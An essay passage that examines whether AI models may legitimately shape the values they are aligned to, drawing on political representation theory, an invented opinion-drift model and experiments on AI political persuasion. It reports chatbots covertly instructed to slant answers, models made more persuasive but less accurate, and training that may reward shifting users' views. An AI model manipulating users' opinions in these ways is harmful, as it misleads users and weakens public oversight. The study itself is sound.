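Developers can also ask people how a model should behave, without waiting for them to rate its answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

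OpenAI chose requests on which people could reasonably disagree and prepared four answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained the rankings. A separate AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

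Researchers and AI models then used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set others aside. OpenAI says that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, that its choice of requests shaped what they told it, and that its methods don't yet capture how people's principles shift over time.

The 80% is a congruence score, so it can't show whether the company's models helped form the opinions they matched. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have learned from it how much doubt a good answer should express. The AI model that applied the Model Spec was also trained on earlier human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how it interpreted the document. The figure is still useful because it shows where people disagreed with the company despite any such influence.

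It is also doubtful whether a survey like this makes a model's values democratic. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes letting experts set a model's norms from letting the people it affects set them. It reports Schuster and Kilov's argument that three supposedly democratic methods aren't democratic procedures: crowdsourcing moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles.

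Even a perfect sample of the public has no power over the developer, and OpenAI's participants were not a perfect sample, since they all had to read English. A developer might still reply that its participants resemble the public. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* connects this kind of reasoning with what Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which a smaller body stands for the public by resembling it.

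### "This model serves human values" as a representative claim

A developer who says that its model serves human values is making what Saward calls a representative claim. Saward's examples were politicians, campaigners and celebrities, so applying his scheme to an AI model is an extension of his work.

The developer is the maker of the claim and the model is its subject. The object is human values as the developer describes them in a document such as the Model Spec or in the predictions of a reward model. The referent is the actual people who hold those values. The audience includes users, business customers, journalists and regulators, many of whom are better placed to hear the claim than most of the people it describes.

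Developers usually put the claim more modestly. OpenAI's 2025 report says the company needs to build systems that reflect the values and priorities of "all the people we serve". Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI "that more people can access, understand, and help shape". Both are still claims about whom the model stands for, so people can ask who chose the description and how they could reject it.

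Fossen distinguishes between acting for people and portraying them. A reward model portrays people as wanting certain kinds of answers, such as reassuring ones. I might agree that people like reassurance and still deny that a chatbot acts for them when it reassures someone about a worrying lump. A thumbs-down button lets a user reject one answer, but it gives her almost no way to say that the developer has misunderstood her values, or that nobody asked the developer to speak for her.

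### The argument for permission

Constructivism offers developers a possible way out of the choice between undesirable influence and doing nothing. The argument would go like this:

1. No values are free of influence, so a developer can't find an untouched set to serve.
2. Influence on values is legitimate if it happens within a reflexive system, one that draws out objections and takes them up.
3. An AI system can be part of a reflexive system, along with its developer, its users, rival models, the press and regulators.
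4. So an AI system may have some influence on the values it is aligned to, as long as the whole system is reflexive.

None of the works discussed above makes this argument. Disch supplies the second premise, but she was writing about politics, and the alignment researchers don't use her standard. The third premise extends her view that legitimacy belongs to systems and not to single speakers. Ballacci's *Constructivist Representation and Democracy* describes a group of constructivist replies that judge a system by the opportunities it gives civil society to challenge it, so the general approach isn't unique to Disch.

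The first premise is well supported. Kanwal and Tran list evidence that people's preferences change with age, hunger, the wording of a question and their past choices. Freezing people's values would also influence them, and would harm them if it kept them from learning. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent experiences that would transform them. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a person whose values change should give some weight to her past, present and future values.

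Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify any particular amount of it. Parents inevitably influence their children's politics, but they don't have to punish them for disagreeing. A chatbot's tone may shift people's opinions by accident, whereas training it to get high ratings may reward it for shifting them. Rewarding a model for influence is much harder to defend, because one way to raise ratings is to make people less inclined to object. Reflexivity relies on objections to reveal problems, so training that rewards their disappearance can't meet the standard.

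The second premise also fits some uses of AI better than others. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some anyway. What Alice eats is mostly her own business and doesn't need a public debate. A default setting that affects how millions of people hear about an election is much more like the political cases Disch had in mind.

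### What would a reflexive AI system need?

Disch doesn't give a list of requirements for AI, but her standard suggests at least four.

**People can see the influence.** Users can't object to a change they haven't noticed. The developer would have to publish where the model differs from surveyed opinion, keep the old surveys, and compare how opinions change among users and similar non-users. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions a model has learned from the way designers present them, which would help show who is responsible for a change. Carroll and colleagues admit it is hard to say what would have happened without the system, and this will get harder if nearly everyone uses one.

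**People have rival sources.** All the simulated people in Qiu and colleagues' study consulted one authority. Druckman's framing experiments give some reason to expect that hearing competing descriptions would reduce its influence. Giving everyone a personalized model would not provide that competition. Qiu and colleagues point out that it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Counting companies isn't enough to establish that people have rival sources, because two companies that train on ratings from the same people may produce models with the same lean.

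**Somebody looks for objections from quiet people as well as vocal ones.** Ratings miss users who give up on a chatbot without complaining, as well as people who never used it but are affected by advice it gave someone else, such as their landlord. Recruiting participants, as OpenAI did, is therefore better than waiting for comments. But if 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, as in Williams and Carroll's simulations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 of them. Their answers will barely change the average, so researchers would have to look for them separately.

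**Objections can change the model.** OpenAI's survey led to some changes, but the company decided which ones, and it says it is less likely to change more basic rules. It had reason to be cautious, because its reviewers had to consider whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale, while participants judged single answers and weren't asked to consider that. A developer should therefore sometimes refuse an objection, but it should give reasons while the decision is still open. Someone outside the company should also be able to demand a change. Otherwise the developer, like the officials in Flint, decides whether complaints against it deserve an answer.

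OpenAI's survey only partly met these requirements. It showed participants competing answers and gathered opinions from people who might never have volunteered them, but it didn't measure the models' effect on those opinions and gave participants no power over the result.

### An illustration of drift

A small invented example shows why a developer could miss the effect of the loop, and how much objections might help. Suppose a developer surveys users on how strongly a chatbot should advise people to settle disputes privately and not go to court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer is 40. The developer trains the chatbot to match, but raters like soothing answers, so it ends up b = 5 points higher, at 45. Over the next year, users move a fraction k = 0.2 of the way from their own opinion to the chatbot's:

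change in opinion = k × b = 0.2 × 5 = 1 point

The next survey gives an average of 41. The developer retrains the chatbot, which again ends up 5 points higher, at 46. Every year the developer compares the chatbot with the latest survey and finds the same 5-point gap, so alignment seems stable. But opinion keeps rising by 1 point a year until it reaches the end of the scale.

Now suppose that people object, and that each year their objections lead the developer to remove r = 25% of the remaining lean. The lean falls from 5 points to 3.75, then to about 2.8, and so on. Opinion moves by 1 point in the first year, 0.75 in the second and 0.56 in the third. The total is

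kb + kb(1 − r) + kb(1 − r)² + … = kb / r = 1 / 0.25 = 4 points

| | Opinion, no objections | Gap, no objections | Opinion, with objections | Gap, with objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| After 1 year | 41 | 5 | 41 | 3.8 |
| After 5 years | 45 | 5 | 43.1 | 1.2 |
| After 10 years | 50 | 5 | 43.8 | 0.3 |
| In the long run | No limit | 5 | 44 | 0 |

Even weak objections can stop the drift, but only after opinion has moved a long way. If they remove only 5% of the lean each year, opinion moves 20 points before it settles. Objections also don't return opinion to 40, and the reflexivity standard doesn't require them to, because users may have had good reasons to change their minds.

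The example's most doubtful assumption is that people go on objecting as strongly as before. If users come to agree with the chatbot, or get used to it, they will probably complain less. Suppose objections remove 25% of the lean in the first year, 12.5% in the second, and half the previous year's percentage each year after that. The lean then never falls below about 2.9 points, and opinion keeps moving by about 0.6 points a year. The drift has no limit, even though people still object and the developer still responds a little every year.

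The example also leaves out almost everything else that affects opinion, such as users talking to each other, reading other things and going to court themselves. Some users trust the chatbot completely and others ignore it, so an average of 44 could mean that everyone moved by 4 points or that only a tenth of them moved by 40. The lean stays the same every year until someone objects, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model the loop amplifies itself even if the developer adds no lean. The example treats every successful objection as an improvement, but if private settlements are better for most people, the objectors have made the chatbot's advice worse, and neither the surveys nor the gap would show this.

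## How do AI systems differ from elected representatives who shape opinion?

The argument for letting an AI system influence the values it serves borrows reflexivity, a standard that Disch designed for politics. Reflexivity depends on people noticing that someone is influencing them, finding others who object, and holding someone accountable. Elections, opposition parties and public speeches help people do this with politicians, but little helps them do it with a chatbot. How much this matters depends partly on how much a chatbot can change people's opinions.

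### How persuasive are conversations with AI?

Presidents rarely change public opinion, and campaign contact late in a general election wins over about one voter in 800. Conversations with AI models have had larger effects, at least in experiments.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had opposed the candidate moved furthest. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect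 reached double digits. Campaign experiments had also found it easier to move people on ballot measures than on general-election candidates.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Models persuaded people most when told to supply facts and evidence, and less when told to tell stories or appeal to moral values. But the claims they made were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

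Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Debaters coached by the AI that had beaten them did not clearly improve. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

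In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers by about 7p.

These effects fade, though not completely:

| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: US presidential candidates | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: UK political issues | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
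| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI on UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| The same study: human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |

The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly. If the lasting effects added up, five conversations about the same policy would leave an effect of 9.5 points. If each conversation only restored what had faded since the last one, the lasting effect would be about 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

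### Experiments and ordinary use

The researchers in these studies paid people to take part and told the models to persuade them. In the 2026 study, the median policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to have a chatbot argue with them about policy for that long. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter costs $48–74 with AI, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning, but concludes that campaigns would struggle to get enough voters into such conversations.

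Ordinary use of AI is also less political than its use in the experiments. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only a minority of people's conversations with AI are about politics, and most of those are practical, with people looking for information, drafting letters or getting help with public offices far more often than they argue. So the experiments probably overstate how much a typical conversation changes someone's politics.

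Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments may also miss some influence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event has no such warning. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which summaries of historical events shifted people's social and political opinions, though nobody had written or requested the summaries to persuade anyone.

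### Can anyone vote a chatbot out?

A majority in a district can replace its legislator if it dislikes what she has been telling people, and she then stops representing everyone there, including her admirers. A dissatisfied chatbot user can only stop using the chatbot, which doesn't stop the user's neighbours from using it.

Users can leave together. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) mentions a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organizers, partly a reaction to AI companies' campaign donations. A boycott puts pressure on a company that needs the money, but it can also distort what the company learns about its users. Suppose 100 people use the chatbot from the earlier example, which encourages people to settle disputes privately. They rate how strongly it should do so, and the average is 40 out of 100. The 20 users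 keenest on going to court, whose average is 10, then stop using it. The remaining 80 have an average of 47.5. If the developer surveys only current users, opinion will appear to have moved 7.5 points towards private settlement, although nobody has changed their mind.

Developers often replace their models more frequently than voters replace legislators, but they choose the successors themselves. A law could let people outside the company reject a new model. It could also let an elected panel of users vote on how a chatbot handles political questions, or let a regulator order a company to withdraw a harmful default setting.

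Lawmakers would still have to decide who gets a vote under such a law. A legislative district has a list of voters, while a popular chatbot has users in many countries and affects people who never use it. A regulator answers to one country's government, which might be tempted to withdraw a chatbot that criticizes it. So a law could give people some power to remove a chatbot, but it would be hard to give that power to everyone the chatbot influences.

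### An advocate or a helper?

A legislator's leaflet carries her name and party, so readers know whose side she is on, and her opponents have reason to reply. People usually consult a chatbot for help. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose and told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views.

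Chatbots seem useful for informing voters, especially about minor races that newspapers hardly cover, but they still have to select which facts to present. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select whatever reinforces a voter's existing leaning, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much.

People may also be less guarded with a helper. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports research in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, and so resisted opposing views less. This can be good, as preliminary evidence suggests that hearing the other side's views from a chatbot reduces hostility towards that side. But the same trust also makes a slanted chatbot more persuasive. In a University of Washington study, 299 Republicans and Democrats used ChatGPT to learn about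 obscure subjects such as covenant marriage (GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed some versions to answer as a partisan would, and these versions significantly influenced participants' opinions (PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*). Politicians are also most likely to persuade people on subjects like these, where few have a settled view.

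Labels on AI-generated content, which the European Union's AI Act already requires, tell people where a message came from but don't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

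Telling people that the source is against them has more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception they held, such as a mistaken belief about rent control, with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. Those who read the strongest version of this warning changed their beliefs 28% less and argued back more. But ChatGPT was telling them what most academic economists think, so by that standard the warning left them worse informed. A politician could issue the same warning about an accurate chatbot just because he disliked its answers.

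Most of the effect remained even after the warning. A chatbot could do more for its users by presenting the best opposing case, since Druckman's experiments suggest that hearing both sides weakens the effect of either. But the developer would then write both sides. An answer from a rival company's model would be closer to what an opposition party provides, though users would have to be persuaded to read it.

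### Private conversations

Neighbours who received the legislator's false leaflet could compare copies, and a reporter could print it. Two people who ask a chatbot about the same subject, however, may get different answers and never find out. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) notes that ChatGPT infers facts about its users and keeps their opinions and preferences for later conversations.

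Models can also treat users differently depending on their politics. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models in simulated and reconstructed online debates were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. Further training on different political material could substantially change this pattern, so it depends partly on developers' choices.

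Tailoring doesn't seem to add much persuasive power. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about a person added only 0.43 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better.

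The larger problem for reflexivity is that people influenced separately can't easily object together. Suppose 10,000 tenants with damp flats each ask the chatbot whether to take their landlord to court, and it gives each of them sensible-sounding reasons to settle. A tenant can't tell whether the advice suits her case or reflects a bias in the model. If a landlords' association had published the same advice in a leaflet, a tenants' union would have answered it within days.

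A politician who shapes people's opinions usually also tells them that they belong to a group, and they can then act together, as the Parisian workers did in 1848. The chatbot has changed what 10,000 tenants do without telling any of them that the others exist. Constructivists defend representatives' influence partly because it can create a constituency that can answer back, and this part of the defence doesn't apply to the chatbot.

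A developer could report how often its chatbot advises people to settle, by type of dispute, and a law could give independent researchers access to more detail. The tenants' union could then find the pattern and organize the tenants. Publishing the conversations themselves would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from their 2026 study, because the rest often contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Summaries avoid these problems but include only the patterns somebody thought to count. The union would also still have to reach the tenants, since the records wouldn't include their names.

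### A few models and very many people

Legislators influence opinion too, but there are many of them and they make different mistakes. If one misleads her district about a tax bill, a colleague may mislead his in the opposite direction. When a chatbot is biased, everyone who uses it is exposed to the same bias, so the errors don't cancel out. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

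A developer can also change a model's influence on all its users at once. In their 2025 study, the researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that they believed to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Both changes came from the developer's further training, and users had no obvious way to notice either.

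Competition reduces this danger if the competitors differ. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model generates. Many pairs were very similar, but where they diverged, Grokipedia leaned further to the right. Someone who reads both may notice what each leaves out. Competition law could keep several providers in business, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes research on assistants that offer users more than one persona.

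But people may consult only one provider even when several are available, like the farmers who never tuned in to the rival radio stations. If conservatives and progressives each choose a chatbot that suits them, competition may make this worse. Competition also leaves developers with a power that politicians don't have over one another. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides in a campaign can use the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will generate arguments for.

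### Who measures public opinion?

Politicians commission private polls, but newspapers and universities also publish polls, and election officials count the votes. An AI developer influences opinion through its chatbot, then chooses whom to ask about the chatbot's answers and how to turn their replies into training data. Because the developer measures opinion itself, it can miss its own influence, as in the drift example.

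Users' ratings are a poor check on this. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people felt their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* also cites research in which users rated ordinary helpful conversations lower than ones that could move them towards false beliefs or towards actions at odds with their own values.

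NPR reports that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias. Vargiu and Nai think regulation should cover how companies train and optimize models, as well as the models' output.

Law could remove most of this conflict of interest by having an outside body, rather than the developer, compare users with non-users over time. That body could also compare a model's influence with the effect of deliberation among people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) makes this second comparison using deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue and researchers record how their opinions change. Opinion changes in 4,088 conversations with AI models were significantly correlated with those in earlier deliberative polls, which is mildly reassuring. But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer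 together, and there was no evidence that the AI conversations did.

An outside body would also have to make disputable choices, such as which deliberative polls to use as a benchmark, but it would have no product to defend. The developer could still ignore its findings unless the law required a response. Non-users would also become a less useful comparison as more of them picked up opinions from friends who use the chatbot.

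### Does the comparison flatter politicians?

Politicians also say different things to different people in private. A canvasser's doorstep conversation leaves no transcript, and historians had to wait decades to read the memos about Reagan's polling. Campaigns are now adopting the private, tailored conversations that make chatbots hard to challenge. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Organized opponents who never see these messages can't reply to them as they would to a candidate's speech.

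In one respect, AI models are much easier to check than elected representatives. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same question 10,000 times while posing as 10,000 different voters, which nobody can do with a senator. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a continuing test of seven major chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question, with Claude and Copilot producing three-quarters of the clear errors.

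Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had run some of the tests through an interface for programmers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers and was still testing them. All of this happened before the midterm elections, when a correction could still help voters.

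A test like this shows what a model tells people, but measuring how the answers change their opinions requires experiments with people. Tests also go out of date when developers change their models. Johnson, for example, remarked to ChatGPT that it had previously refused to discuss politics with him. A researcher posing as a new user also can't easily reproduce what happens after someone has confided in a chatbot for two years.

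Legislators are much harder to test than chatbots, but voters can vote them out without any test. Researchers who find a political lean in a chatbot still need the developer, a regulator or a court to act on it.
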